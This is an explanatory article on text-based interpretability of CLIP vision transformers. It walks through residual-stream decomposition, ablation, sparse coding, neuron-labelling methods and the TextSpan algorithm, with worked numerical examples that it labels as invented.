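# Decomposing vision transformer representations into components described in text

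## How CLIP turns an image into a vector that can be compared with words

A vision transformer is a neural network that converts an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that a program can use to classify the image or find similar ones. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning. Researchers use text-based decomposition methods to find out what they represent. They split the vector into the pieces that the network's internal parts added to it, then look for words or sentences that match each piece. Most of this work uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, because its image and text vectors are in the same space, so they can be compared. The aim is partly practical, since someone who knows which part of a network represents the background of a photo can check whether a classifier relies on the background and can try removing that part.

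The methods depend on a few features of the network's design, which are easiest to see by following a photo, say of a dog, through the network.

### From pixels to one vector

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the transformer, already the dominant design in language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, called tokens, so the network cuts the picture into a sequence of square patches. A photo 224 pixels wide and high, cut into patches 14 pixels wide and high, gives a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, and a learned matrix maps these to a vector of fixed width (1,024 numbers in the "Large" version of the model). The network then adds a position vector to each patch's vector to mark where in the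 photo the patch came from.

The network adds one extra token, the class token, to the 256 patch tokens. It corresponds to no patch and starts as the same learned vector for every image. It accumulates information about the whole image, and its final state is the network's output.

The tokens then pass through 24 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens through 16 attention heads that run in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks a head's work into three steps. The head multiplies every token by a matrix to get a "value" vector. It then takes a weighted average of these values, using weights that it computes from the tokens and that sum to one. Finally, it multiplies the average by a second matrix and adds the result to the receiving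 token. For the class token, a head's output is therefore a blend of information from different patches, some weighted heavily and some hardly at all. The MLP block is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately.

Neither block overwrites a token. Each adds its output to what was already there. If $Z^{l}$ stands for all the tokens after layer $l$, then

$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \text{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}).$$

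These formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each block. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. In the Large model, the final class token is the sum of 409 vectors, leaving aside some constant terms. These are its starting vector, the outputs of 24 × 16 = 384 heads, and the outputs of 24 MLP blocks.

CLIP then uses a learned matrix to project the final class token into the joint space, which also contains the text vectors. In the Large model, this space has 768 dimensions.

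### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder, which can be a vision transformer, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same size. The training task is a matching game: given a batch of 32,768 images and their 32,768 captions, work out which caption goes with which image. The score for a pairing is the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

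$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert \, \lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert},$$

where the top line is the dot product and the bottom line divides out the lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the image and caption vectors of pair $i$, each scaled to length 1, the loss for picking the right caption is

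$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}.$$

A symmetric term covers picking the right image for a caption, and CLIP minimises the average of the two terms. The loss falls when true pairs move closer and false pairs move apart. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the model separates close scores. It started at 0.07 and fell during training to 0.01, the lowest value allowed.

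The same scores can be used to classify images. Suppose someone wants to sort photos into dogs, cats and teapots. They write "A photo of a dog." and the equivalent for the other two, encode the three sentences, and compare each with the vector for the photo. Say the cosine similarities are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20 (invented numbers). Dividing by the temperature of 0.01 gives 27, 24 and 20. Exponentiating these and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.1%, so the answer is "dog". At the starting temperature of 0.07, the same similarities would have given 50%, 32% and 18%. Because the differences between similarities are so small, a method that removes a part can change the answer even if it shifts a score by only a few hundredths.

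This is called zero-shot classification because nobody trained the model on these categories. Radford and colleagues' best model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, matching a standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. Putting the class name in a sentence improves ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, partly because single words can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird. The same ambiguity affects any method that describes part of a network with a single word.

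Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the joint space even after training, with centres 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. They named this the modality gap. Its cause is still in dispute. Liang and colleagues attributed it to the random starting weights of the two encoders together with a loss that preserves the separation, but Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and a gap still opened at low temperature. CLIP can rank captions against a photo despite the gap, but rebuilding an image vector from text vectors is harder, and researchers usually subtract each region's average from its vectors first.

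### Why a sum comes apart

When 3 and 5 are added to make 8, the 3 clearly contributes 3. When they are multiplied to make 15, there is no good way to say how much of the 15 is due to the 3, because its effect depends on the 5. Non-linear functions generally behave like the product, and a neural network as a whole is non-linear, so splitting its output among the input pixels always involves a debatable convention.

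The end of a vision transformer is easier to decompose because the final class token is a plain sum and the projection into the joint space is linear. Projecting the sum gives the same result as projecting each piece and adding the results. Each of the 409 vectors therefore has its own projection in the joint space, where it can be compared with a sentence. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an exact formula for this decomposition that also divides each head's contribution among the patches.

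Just before the projection, CLIP normalises the class token using a scaling factor that depends on the whole vector, so this step is not linear. The usual fix is to compute the factor once for each image and hold it constant, which makes the step linear for that image. The same fix works for the division by length in the cosine formula.

The table below shows how the dog photo's scores split, again with invented numbers. The last column gives the same head's average contribution over a large set of images.

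| Caption | From one head | From everything else | Total | The head's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| cat | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| teapot | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The 0.12 is the head's direct effect on the "dog" score, meaning what the head adds without passing through later layers. A head in layer 5 also changes the input to every later layer, and that indirect effect appears in the table under the later parts. The split is arithmetically exact, but it doesn't show how a part came to produce its output.

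How much this matters is an empirical question, and a result from language models gives some reason for caution. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's direct effect on the top answer of a 7-billion-parameter model, then measured the total change when they replaced the layer's output and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total change was smaller than the direct effect, even though it included damage to later layers. When they disabled one attention layer, a later one often increased its own contribution and made up part of the loss. The size of a part's direct effect therefore doesn't prove whether the model needs that part or leaves it unused. CLIP's image encoder may well behave differently, but being able to write its output as a sum doesn't rule out the same pattern.

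### Removing a part

Ablation means replacing a part's output to see what changes. Zero-ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean-ablation replaces it with the part's average output over a dataset. *Successor Heads* (2023) explains that one can measure a head's direct effect alone by running the model normally, then subtracting the head's output from the residual stream at the end and adding the replacement there.

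The choice of replacement can change the classifier's answer. Zero-ablating the head in the table leaves scores of 0.15 for "dog", 0.17 for "cat" and 0.16 for "teapot", so the answer becomes "cat". Mean-ablating it gives 0.22, 0.21 and 0.21, so the answer narrowly remains "dog". (The lengths change too, but that rescales all three scores equally.) The results differ because this head adds slightly more to the score for "dog" than to the others, whatever the image shows. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), zero-ablation removes both the average and the variation around it, while mean-ablation removes only the variation. Mean-ablation is therefore better for finding out what a head contributes about a particular photo.

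Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give a second reason to avoid zeros. Ablation can hurt a model by deleting information, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also hurt by "spoofing", which means giving later layers a replacement value that they may never have received in training. Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. On a grammatical task in the small language model GPT-2, that constant did 11% as much damage as zero-ablation for the median component, and 33% as much as mean-ablation. Most of the damage measured by the two standard methods on this task therefore came from spoofing. The problem should be milder when researchers ablate only direct effects, since no later layer receives the replacement, but it fully applies when the change passes through the rest of the network.

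### Describing a vector with a few words

A vector in the joint space can be described by ranking a long list of words by how well each one matches it, but the top of the ranking tends to fill up with near-synonyms. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025), which studied heads in text-generating models, found that descriptions from simple ranking were noisier and much more redundant than those from a method that accounts for the words it has already chosen.

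That method comes from sparse coding, which Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, describe as representing data with linear combinations of a few dictionary elements. Here the dictionary is a matrix $D$ whose columns are text vectors, and the task is to find weights $\alpha$, at most $k$ of them different from zero, that bring $D\alpha$ as close as possible to the target $x$:

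$$\min_{\alpha}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - D\alpha\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\alpha\rVert_0 \le k.$$

The limit on $k$ is meant to keep explanations easy for people to understand. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

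Finding the best set of $k$ entries is NP-hard in general, so for a dictionary of thousands of words nobody tries. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a common shortcut:

1. Pick the dictionary entry that best matches the target.
2. Refit the weights of all the entries chosen so far, by least squares.
3. Subtract the resulting approximation from the target.
4. Repeat with the remainder, until there are $k$ entries.

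A two-dimensional example shows why the algorithm refits the weights. Let the target be (2.6, 0.8) and the dictionary contain "beach" = (1, 0), "sea" = (0.6, 0.8) and "teapot" = (−0.8, 0.6). Their dot products with the target are 2.6, 2.2 and −1.6, so the algorithm picks "beach" first with a weight of 2.6, leaving a remainder of (0, 0.8). It picks "sea" next, because "sea" has a larger dot product with the remainder than "teapot" does (0.64 against 0.48). Refitting both weights gives 2 × "beach" + 1 × "sea", which is exactly the target. The weight on "beach" drops from 2.6 to 2 because "sea" now accounts for part of the target that "beach" covered at first. The older algorithm, plain matching pursuit, would have kept the 2.6 and left an error. After each refit the remainder is at right angles to every entry already chosen, which explains the word "orthogonal", as *A First Course in Sparse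 Optimization* (2026) notes.

The procedure is greedy, so an early bad choice stays in the set. Another version handles many vectors at once, such as one head's contributions to thousands of photos, and in each round picks the entry that best matches the whole collection. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) showed that TextSpan, the algorithm Gandelsman and colleagues devised for labelling CLIP's heads, is a close variant of this version.

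### What words add to a heatmap

Before this work, the standard way to explain an image model's output was a heatmap, which colours the regions of the photo that mattered most. Heatmaps are good for catching a classifier that relies on the wrong object, but much less useful for questions about properties. If a heatmap highlights the car in a photo of a red car, a viewer still cannot tell whether its colour, shape or object type made the difference. Number is even harder to show, because the "two" in a photo of two dogs is not located in either dog. Gandelsman and colleagues criticise heatmaps for this limitation with attributes such as size and shape, and their own results show that text can name properties directly. The best-matching sentences for one head in CLIP included "Image with six subjects" and "Image with four people", while those for another were nearly all about colour.

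A label of this kind shows which sentences a head's output aligns with, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was quite poor at counting objects in synthetic scenes, so a head labeled with sentences about numbers does not necessarily count correctly.

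## Words for single neurons, 2017 to 2022

Before researchers split CLIP's image vector into parts, they tried to describe networks one neuron at a time. A neuron is a unit in a network that outputs a single number, its activation. In a vision transformer, the neurons are in the MLP blocks, and each has an activation for every token. Most early studies were of convolutional networks, an older design that slides small learned filters across an image. In these networks, "neuron" usually means one filter, and its activations form a coarse map of where the filter's pattern appears in the image.

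People can label a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most, but this takes too long for thousands of neurons. The methods below automated the labeling, first with a fixed list of concepts and later with free text.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a dataset called Broden, which has labels for most images pixel by pixel. The labels cover 584 kinds of object, 234 object parts and 468 scenes, as well as materials, textures and colours. The method has four steps:

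1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two sets of regions share, divided by the total area that they cover:

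$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the marked region for neuron $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region with the label $c$. The neuron gets the highest-scoring concept as its label if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low. If a neuron's regions and the "lamp" regions have the same total area, a score of 0.04 means that they share only about 8% of it. Bau and colleagues reported that the threshold affected how many neurons got a label but not how the networks ranked.

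Network Dissection compared networks from four families (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet) and had human raters check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. People could agree on a meaning for 194 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer. For these neurons, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden, the dataset that supplied the automatic labels, had too few suitable words for simple visual patterns.

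Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are the right thing to label. They treated the 256 activations at each position in the last layer as a point in 256-dimensional space, then rotated that space at random so that each neuron became a mixture of the original ones. Undoing the rotation afterwards leaves the network's answers unchanged. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons did, so single neurons were much easier to name.

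That finding doesn't extend to every part of a transformer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that applying a non-linear function to each neuron separately, as MLP layers do, can make single neurons meaningful. The residual stream has no such function, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

### Neurons for ideas in CLIP

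In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, whose image encoders were convolutional networks rather than vision transformers. They labelled neurons by hand, using the dataset images that activated each neuron most, artificial images optimised to maximise its activation, and pictures of English words. One neuron responded to photos of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Others responded to an emotion, a region of the world or a famous person, also across photos, text and drawings.

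With thousands of neurons in a layer, the team could have found a few good examples even if most neurons looked random, so they also classified a sample of 50. They judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and 6% made no sense to them.

The labels helped the team predict errors. Many neurons responded to both an object and its written name, so the team expected that writing a word on a photo would mislead CLIP, and it did. The most successful of these "typographic attacks" produced the intended wrong answer for 97% of images while changing about 7% of the pixels.

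### Free text without a fixed list

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built a system called MILAN that writes a phrase for each neuron. It takes the 15 images that activate the neuron most and marks the regions where the activation is high. A captioning model then proposes 50 descriptions $d$ of what these regions $E$ have in common, and MILAN picks the one with the highest score:

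$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

The first term is high if a person would probably describe these regions as $d$. The second penalises phrases that people would use for almost any neuron. In an invented example, "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.06 and 0.001. An ordinary captioner would output "animals". MILAN scores "animals" at −1.70 and "grass near animals" at −1.43, so it outputs the more specific phrase.

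To train the models that estimate these probabilities, Hernandez and colleagues collected three human descriptions for each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, including 1,200 neurons in DINO, a vision transformer. They held out four networks in turn and measured how similar in meaning MILAN's descriptions were to the human ones. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. It still scored 0.34 on DINO when trained only on convolutional networks.

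They also used the labels to make a classifier less easily misled by text in images. They trained the classifier on photos of ten classes, half of them with the class name printed in a corner, and tested it on photos with random class names. The misleading text cut accuracy from 69.9% to 58.8%. Of the 1,024 neurons the team examined, MILAN labelled 300 as related to text, and deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting neurons without regard to their labels gained less than one point. The 4.9-point gain is somewhat inflated because the team used the misleading photos to decide when to stop deleting; without them, the gain was 3.1 points.

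MILAN needed tens of thousands of human descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, needed none, because they let CLIP judge which words fit which images. The network under study can be any vision model. Their method works as follows:

1. Give CLIP a set of unlabelled images and a text pool, by default the 20,000 most common English words, and compute the dot product of every image vector with every word vector.
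2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the neuron's average activation on each.
3. Choose the word whose pattern of CLIP scores across the images best matches the neuron's pattern of activations.

The obvious way to match two patterns is cosine similarity, but it did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng instead adapted MILAN's score:

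$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_i \log\bigl(1 + w_i\,(p(t \mid x_i) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t).$$

Here $p(t \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP gives to word $t$ for image $x_i$, and $w_i$ is the confidence that the image shows what the neuron detects. The weight falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for the rest, so only the top hundred images contribute to the sum. Because the weights are below 1, an image that doesn't fit the word at all lowers the score by at most 6.2 points, so a single odd image cannot rule out an otherwise good word.

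Oikarinen and Weng tested this method on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50, each of which stands for one ImageNet class. With the class names as candidate labels, the method labelled 95% of the neurons correctly, compared with 15.9% when using cosine similarity. It labelled five layers of the network in under 4 minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection more than 4 hours. It did less well on hidden neurons, where the descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of the 500 checked. That figure is probably the better guide to how the method does in practice, since the meanings of output neurons are already known.

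### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, have no single right label. Hernandez and colleagues show one that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description missed the cupcakes. Goh and colleagues found one in CLIP that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These have little in common except their spelling, so a label naming only one would be misleading.

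The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. If so, the features cannot all have their own neurons, but each can have its own direction in activation space if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have room for a vast number of such directions.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

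Rarity matters because features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, reading off a neighbour by dot product gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31 instead of 0, and reading off either of the two far corners gives cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The network's last step sets negative values to zero, which removes the −0.81 but leaves some of the positive interference. This error is tolerable if features rarely occur together, but if they often do, the errors add up and storing fewer features works better.

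Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" how far their results apply to real networks, and superposition may not fully explain polysemantic neurons. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features. The Philadelphia neuron also looks less random than simple packing would suggest. Goh and colleagues thought such pairings might be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet distinguish the words, though they did not rule out coincidence.

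Superposition would also explain the reverse case, in which a concept has no neuron of its own. OpenAI researchers reported that CLIP often recognised photos taken in San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers have since found many directions that come much closer than neurons to having a single meaning. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find such directions.

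### What the activation leaves out

Even a neuron with one clear meaning has two sides, and these methods describe only one of them. An MLP neuron adds to each token its activation multiplied by a fixed vector:

$$e(I) = p(I)\, w.$$

The labels describe only $p(I)$, the activation on image $I$, and not $w$ or what later layers do with the result. Two neurons that both respond to dogs would get the same label even if one raised the score for "dog" and the other lowered it. Deleting neurons, as Hernandez and colleagues did, can show that a group of them matters, but it doesn't describe each neuron's effect in words.

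In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) note that a single neuron in CLIP's vision transformers has a negligible direct effect on the representation, and that removing one reveals little because other neurons encode the same concept. They then describe each neuron by its effect on the output through later attention heads.

The labels also rest on a small share of each neuron's activity: the top 0.5% of activations in Network Dissection, 15 images in MILAN and 100 in CLIP-Dissect. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images that activated an "East Africa" neuron to different degrees, without knowing how strongly each image activated it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly about the ethnicity of people in the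 photo. A label based on the top images would have left out this link to ethnicity, which is arguably the more important fact about the neuron.

The failure of cosine similarity in CLIP-Dissect suggests that including weaker activations is not an easy fix. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a later method that divides a neuron's activations into ranges, but adds that low activations can make interpretations ambiguous.

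### Agents that run their own experiments

Since 2022, methods have mainly shifted from labelling a neuron in one pass to testing the label. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that gives the vision-language model GPT-4V tools for working out what a neuron detects. MAIA writes short programs that find the most activating images in a dataset, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. For example, it can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether the wearer affects the response, then revise its hypothesis and test again.

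Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three networks: a ResNet-152, DINO and a convolutional CLIP model. To score a label, they had one language model write prompts for images that should or should not activate the neuron, and another choose the prompts that fitted the label best and worst. They then generated images from the chosen prompts and measured the neuron's activations. MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as labels from human experts with the same tools. MAIA needed human guidance because it tended to favour its first hypothesis and draw conclusions from a few images.

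When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tested MAIA with a newer model, GPT-4o, MAIA produced no description on the first attempt for about 10 neurons in a ResNet and 20 in a vision transformer. Cost is another obstacle. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for dictionaries of thousands of concepts but affordable once a selection step has reduced them to a handful. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an agent with similar tools to find which visual attributes a whole classifier, rather than a single neuron, depends on.

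Methods from 2026 apply the same principle to neuron labels. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* constructs images around a proposed concept and checks whether the neuron responds as expected. In *LINE* (2026), a language model proposes labels over several rounds, and an image editor then removes the named object from a photo while keeping the rest of the scene. In the examples shown, the neuron's activation dropped. These tests provide better evidence than a correlation. Benchmarks such as *CoSy* (2024) also now score descriptions systematically. But the experiments change the image and measure the neuron, so they don't show what the neuron adds to the representation.

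## Splitting CLIP's image vector by attention head and patch, 2023

In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues analyzed CLIP's output rather than single neurons. They wrote its image vector as a sum of nearly 100,000 vectors, one for each attention head at each image position, and used CLIP's text encoder to describe them. The method requires a set of images and a list of candidate sentences, but no extra training or human labels.

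They studied three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP. The models were ViT-B/16 (Base), ViT-L/14 (Large) and ViT-H/14 (Huge), named for their size and patch width. All three were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. The head labels below come from ViT-L/14.

### From one vector to 98,688

The final class token is a sum, and its projection into the joint space is linear. For a model with $L$ layers and projection matrix $P$, the image vector is therefore

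$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P\,[Z^0]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\text{Attention}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\text{MLP}^l(\hat Z^l)]_{\text{cls}}.$$

The subscript "cls" denotes the class token. The patch tokens are missing from the formula because CLIP discards them after the last layer. They affect the output only through the attention blocks.

The attention terms split further. Let $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ be the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $i$. Once these weights are known, the rest of the head's calculation is linear, so its two matrices merge into a single matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ and its output becomes a sum over positions:

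$$[\text{Attention}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}.$$

The vector $c_{i,l,h}$ is what one head adds to the image vector from one position. Position 0 is the class token, and positions 1 to $N$ are the patches. The attention weights come from a non-linear calculation involving all the tokens. The formula takes these weights as given, so it shows how much a head draws from each position but not why.

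Layer normalisation enters in two places. Before each block, it rescales the tokens that the block receives. This leaves the sum intact, because the block still adds its output to the residual stream, and $z_i^{l-1}$ in the formula simply becomes the rescaled token. The normalisation just before the projection needs more care. It takes the final class token $x$, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned vector $\gamma$ and adds a learned vector $\beta$. Gandelsman and colleagues rearrange this as

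$$\text{LN}(x) = \left[\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\right] * x \;-\; \left[\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right],$$

where $*$ multiplies entry by entry and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They run the model on the image, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and hold them fixed. The first bracket then only rescales coordinates, so they merge it into $P$. The second bracket is a single leftover vector for each image, and they divide it equally among all the $c_{i,l,h}$. This equal split is a convention, but a fairly harmless one. Every head and every position gets the same share, so comparisons between heads, or between patches of the same photo, come out the same.

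ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and works on 257 tokens, so there are 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 of these vectors. Each has 768 entries, so one photo produces about 76 million numbers. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) gives the complete sum, which also includes the MLP terms and the starting class token, another 25 vectors in this model.

Nobody can inspect 98,688 vectors for every photo, so the next step is to add them up along one axis or another:

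$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{\text{token}}^{i} = \sum_{l,\,h} c_{i,l,h}.$$

Adding over positions gives 384 vectors, one for each head, and adding over layers and heads gives 257, one for each position. All of these vectors are in the joint space, so the dot product of each one with the vector for "dog" gives how much it contributes to the "dog" score, before CLIP divides by the vectors' lengths. The table below shows this for an invented model with two heads and three patches.

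| | Dog's face | Grass | Sky | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Head B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Patch's total | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The right-hand column shows which head raised the score, and the bottom row shows where in the photo the increase came from. Each adds up to 0.13.

### Most of the direct effect comes from four layers

Before labelling anything, Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms affect zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They mean-ablated only the terms' direct effects, replacing each with its average over the ImageNet validation set.

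| Model | Nothing replaced | All MLP terms | Position 0 in all heads | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Averaging out all 24 MLP blocks in ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy by only 1.13 percentage points. Replacing the terms from all but the last four attention layers also made little difference, but accuracy fell steeply once those four were replaced too. The team therefore set aside the MLPs and the earlier attention layers, which left 64 of the 384 heads to label.

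Mean-ablation keeps a term's average, so a block could add a large vector to every image's representation and still appear unimportant if that vector hardly changed between images. In their 2024 study of neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues describe the direct effects of CLIP's MLP layers as close to constant, which fits this explanation. The test also leaves out the indirect effects of the MLPs and of the first 20 attention layers, which the team lists as a main limitation of the 2023 work.

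The test also covers only one task, identifying the object in an ImageNet photo. Another task, such as reading a sign, might depend more on terms that hardly matter here.

### How TextSpan picks texts for a head

A head produces a different vector for every image. To describe the head as a whole, Gandelsman and colleagues look for a few texts that capture how its output varies across many images. For $K$ images with head outputs $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and average $c_{\text{avg}}$, they define the variance that a set of texts $\mathcal{T}$ explains as

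$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\right\rVert^2.$$

$\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that is a weighted sum of the text vectors. If the texts explain all the variance, they account for every difference between the head's outputs on different images.

Principal component analysis (PCA) solves a similar problem when any direction is allowed, but the directions it finds have no text descriptions. If each direction must be the vector of a text from a fixed pool, no formula gives the best set, so TextSpan picks texts one at a time, as matching pursuit does.

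It takes three inputs. The matrix $C$ has one row for each image, containing the head's output. The matrix $R$ has one row for each text in the pool, containing the text's vector. The number $m$ is how many texts to pick. Before the first round, TextSpan removes from each text vector any part that lies outside the space of the head's outputs, since the head cannot produce it. It then works as follows:

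1. Start with an empty list of texts and a matrix $C'$ of zeros, which will hold the reconstruction of the head's outputs.
2. Compute $D = RC^{\top}$. Row $j$ of $D$ contains the dot products of text $j$ with the head's output on every image.
3. Find the row of $D$ with the highest variance and add its text to the list. Call its vector $r$.
4. For each image, compute the part of the output that lies along $r$, which is $\frac{\langle C[k],\,r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$. Add it to $C'$ and subtract it from $C$.
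5. Subtract from every text vector in $R$ the part that lies along $r$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the list has $m$ texts.

A two-dimensional example shows what steps 4 and 5 achieve. Suppose a head's outputs on three images are (3, 1), (−3, 0) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0). The pool contains three texts:

| Text | Vector | Dot products with the three outputs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
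| "red" | (1, 0) | 3, −3, 0 | 6 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67 |
| "red ball" | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6, −1.8, −0.8 | 3.55 |

The outputs have a total variance of 6.67. TextSpan first picks "red", which explains 6 (90%) of it, then removes the "red" direction from the outputs and the texts. The outputs become (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), "red" becomes (0, 0), and "red ball" shrinks to (0, 0.8). The variances in the second round are 0 for "red", 0.67 for "round" and 0.43 for "red ball", so TextSpan picks "round", and the two texts together explain all the variance. Ranking the texts by their original variance would have put "red ball" second, although most of its variance came from redness, which "red" had already covered.

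The example also shows a limit of these labels. The second image's output points directly away from "red", which adds as much to the variance as an output pointing towards it would. But the label describes only the images at one end of the direction.

Variance is also unaffected by anything that is the same for every image. This helps because a constant offset between image and text vectors, such as the modality gap, doesn't change which text TextSpan picks. But it means TextSpan can't pick a text to describe a vector that a head adds to every image.

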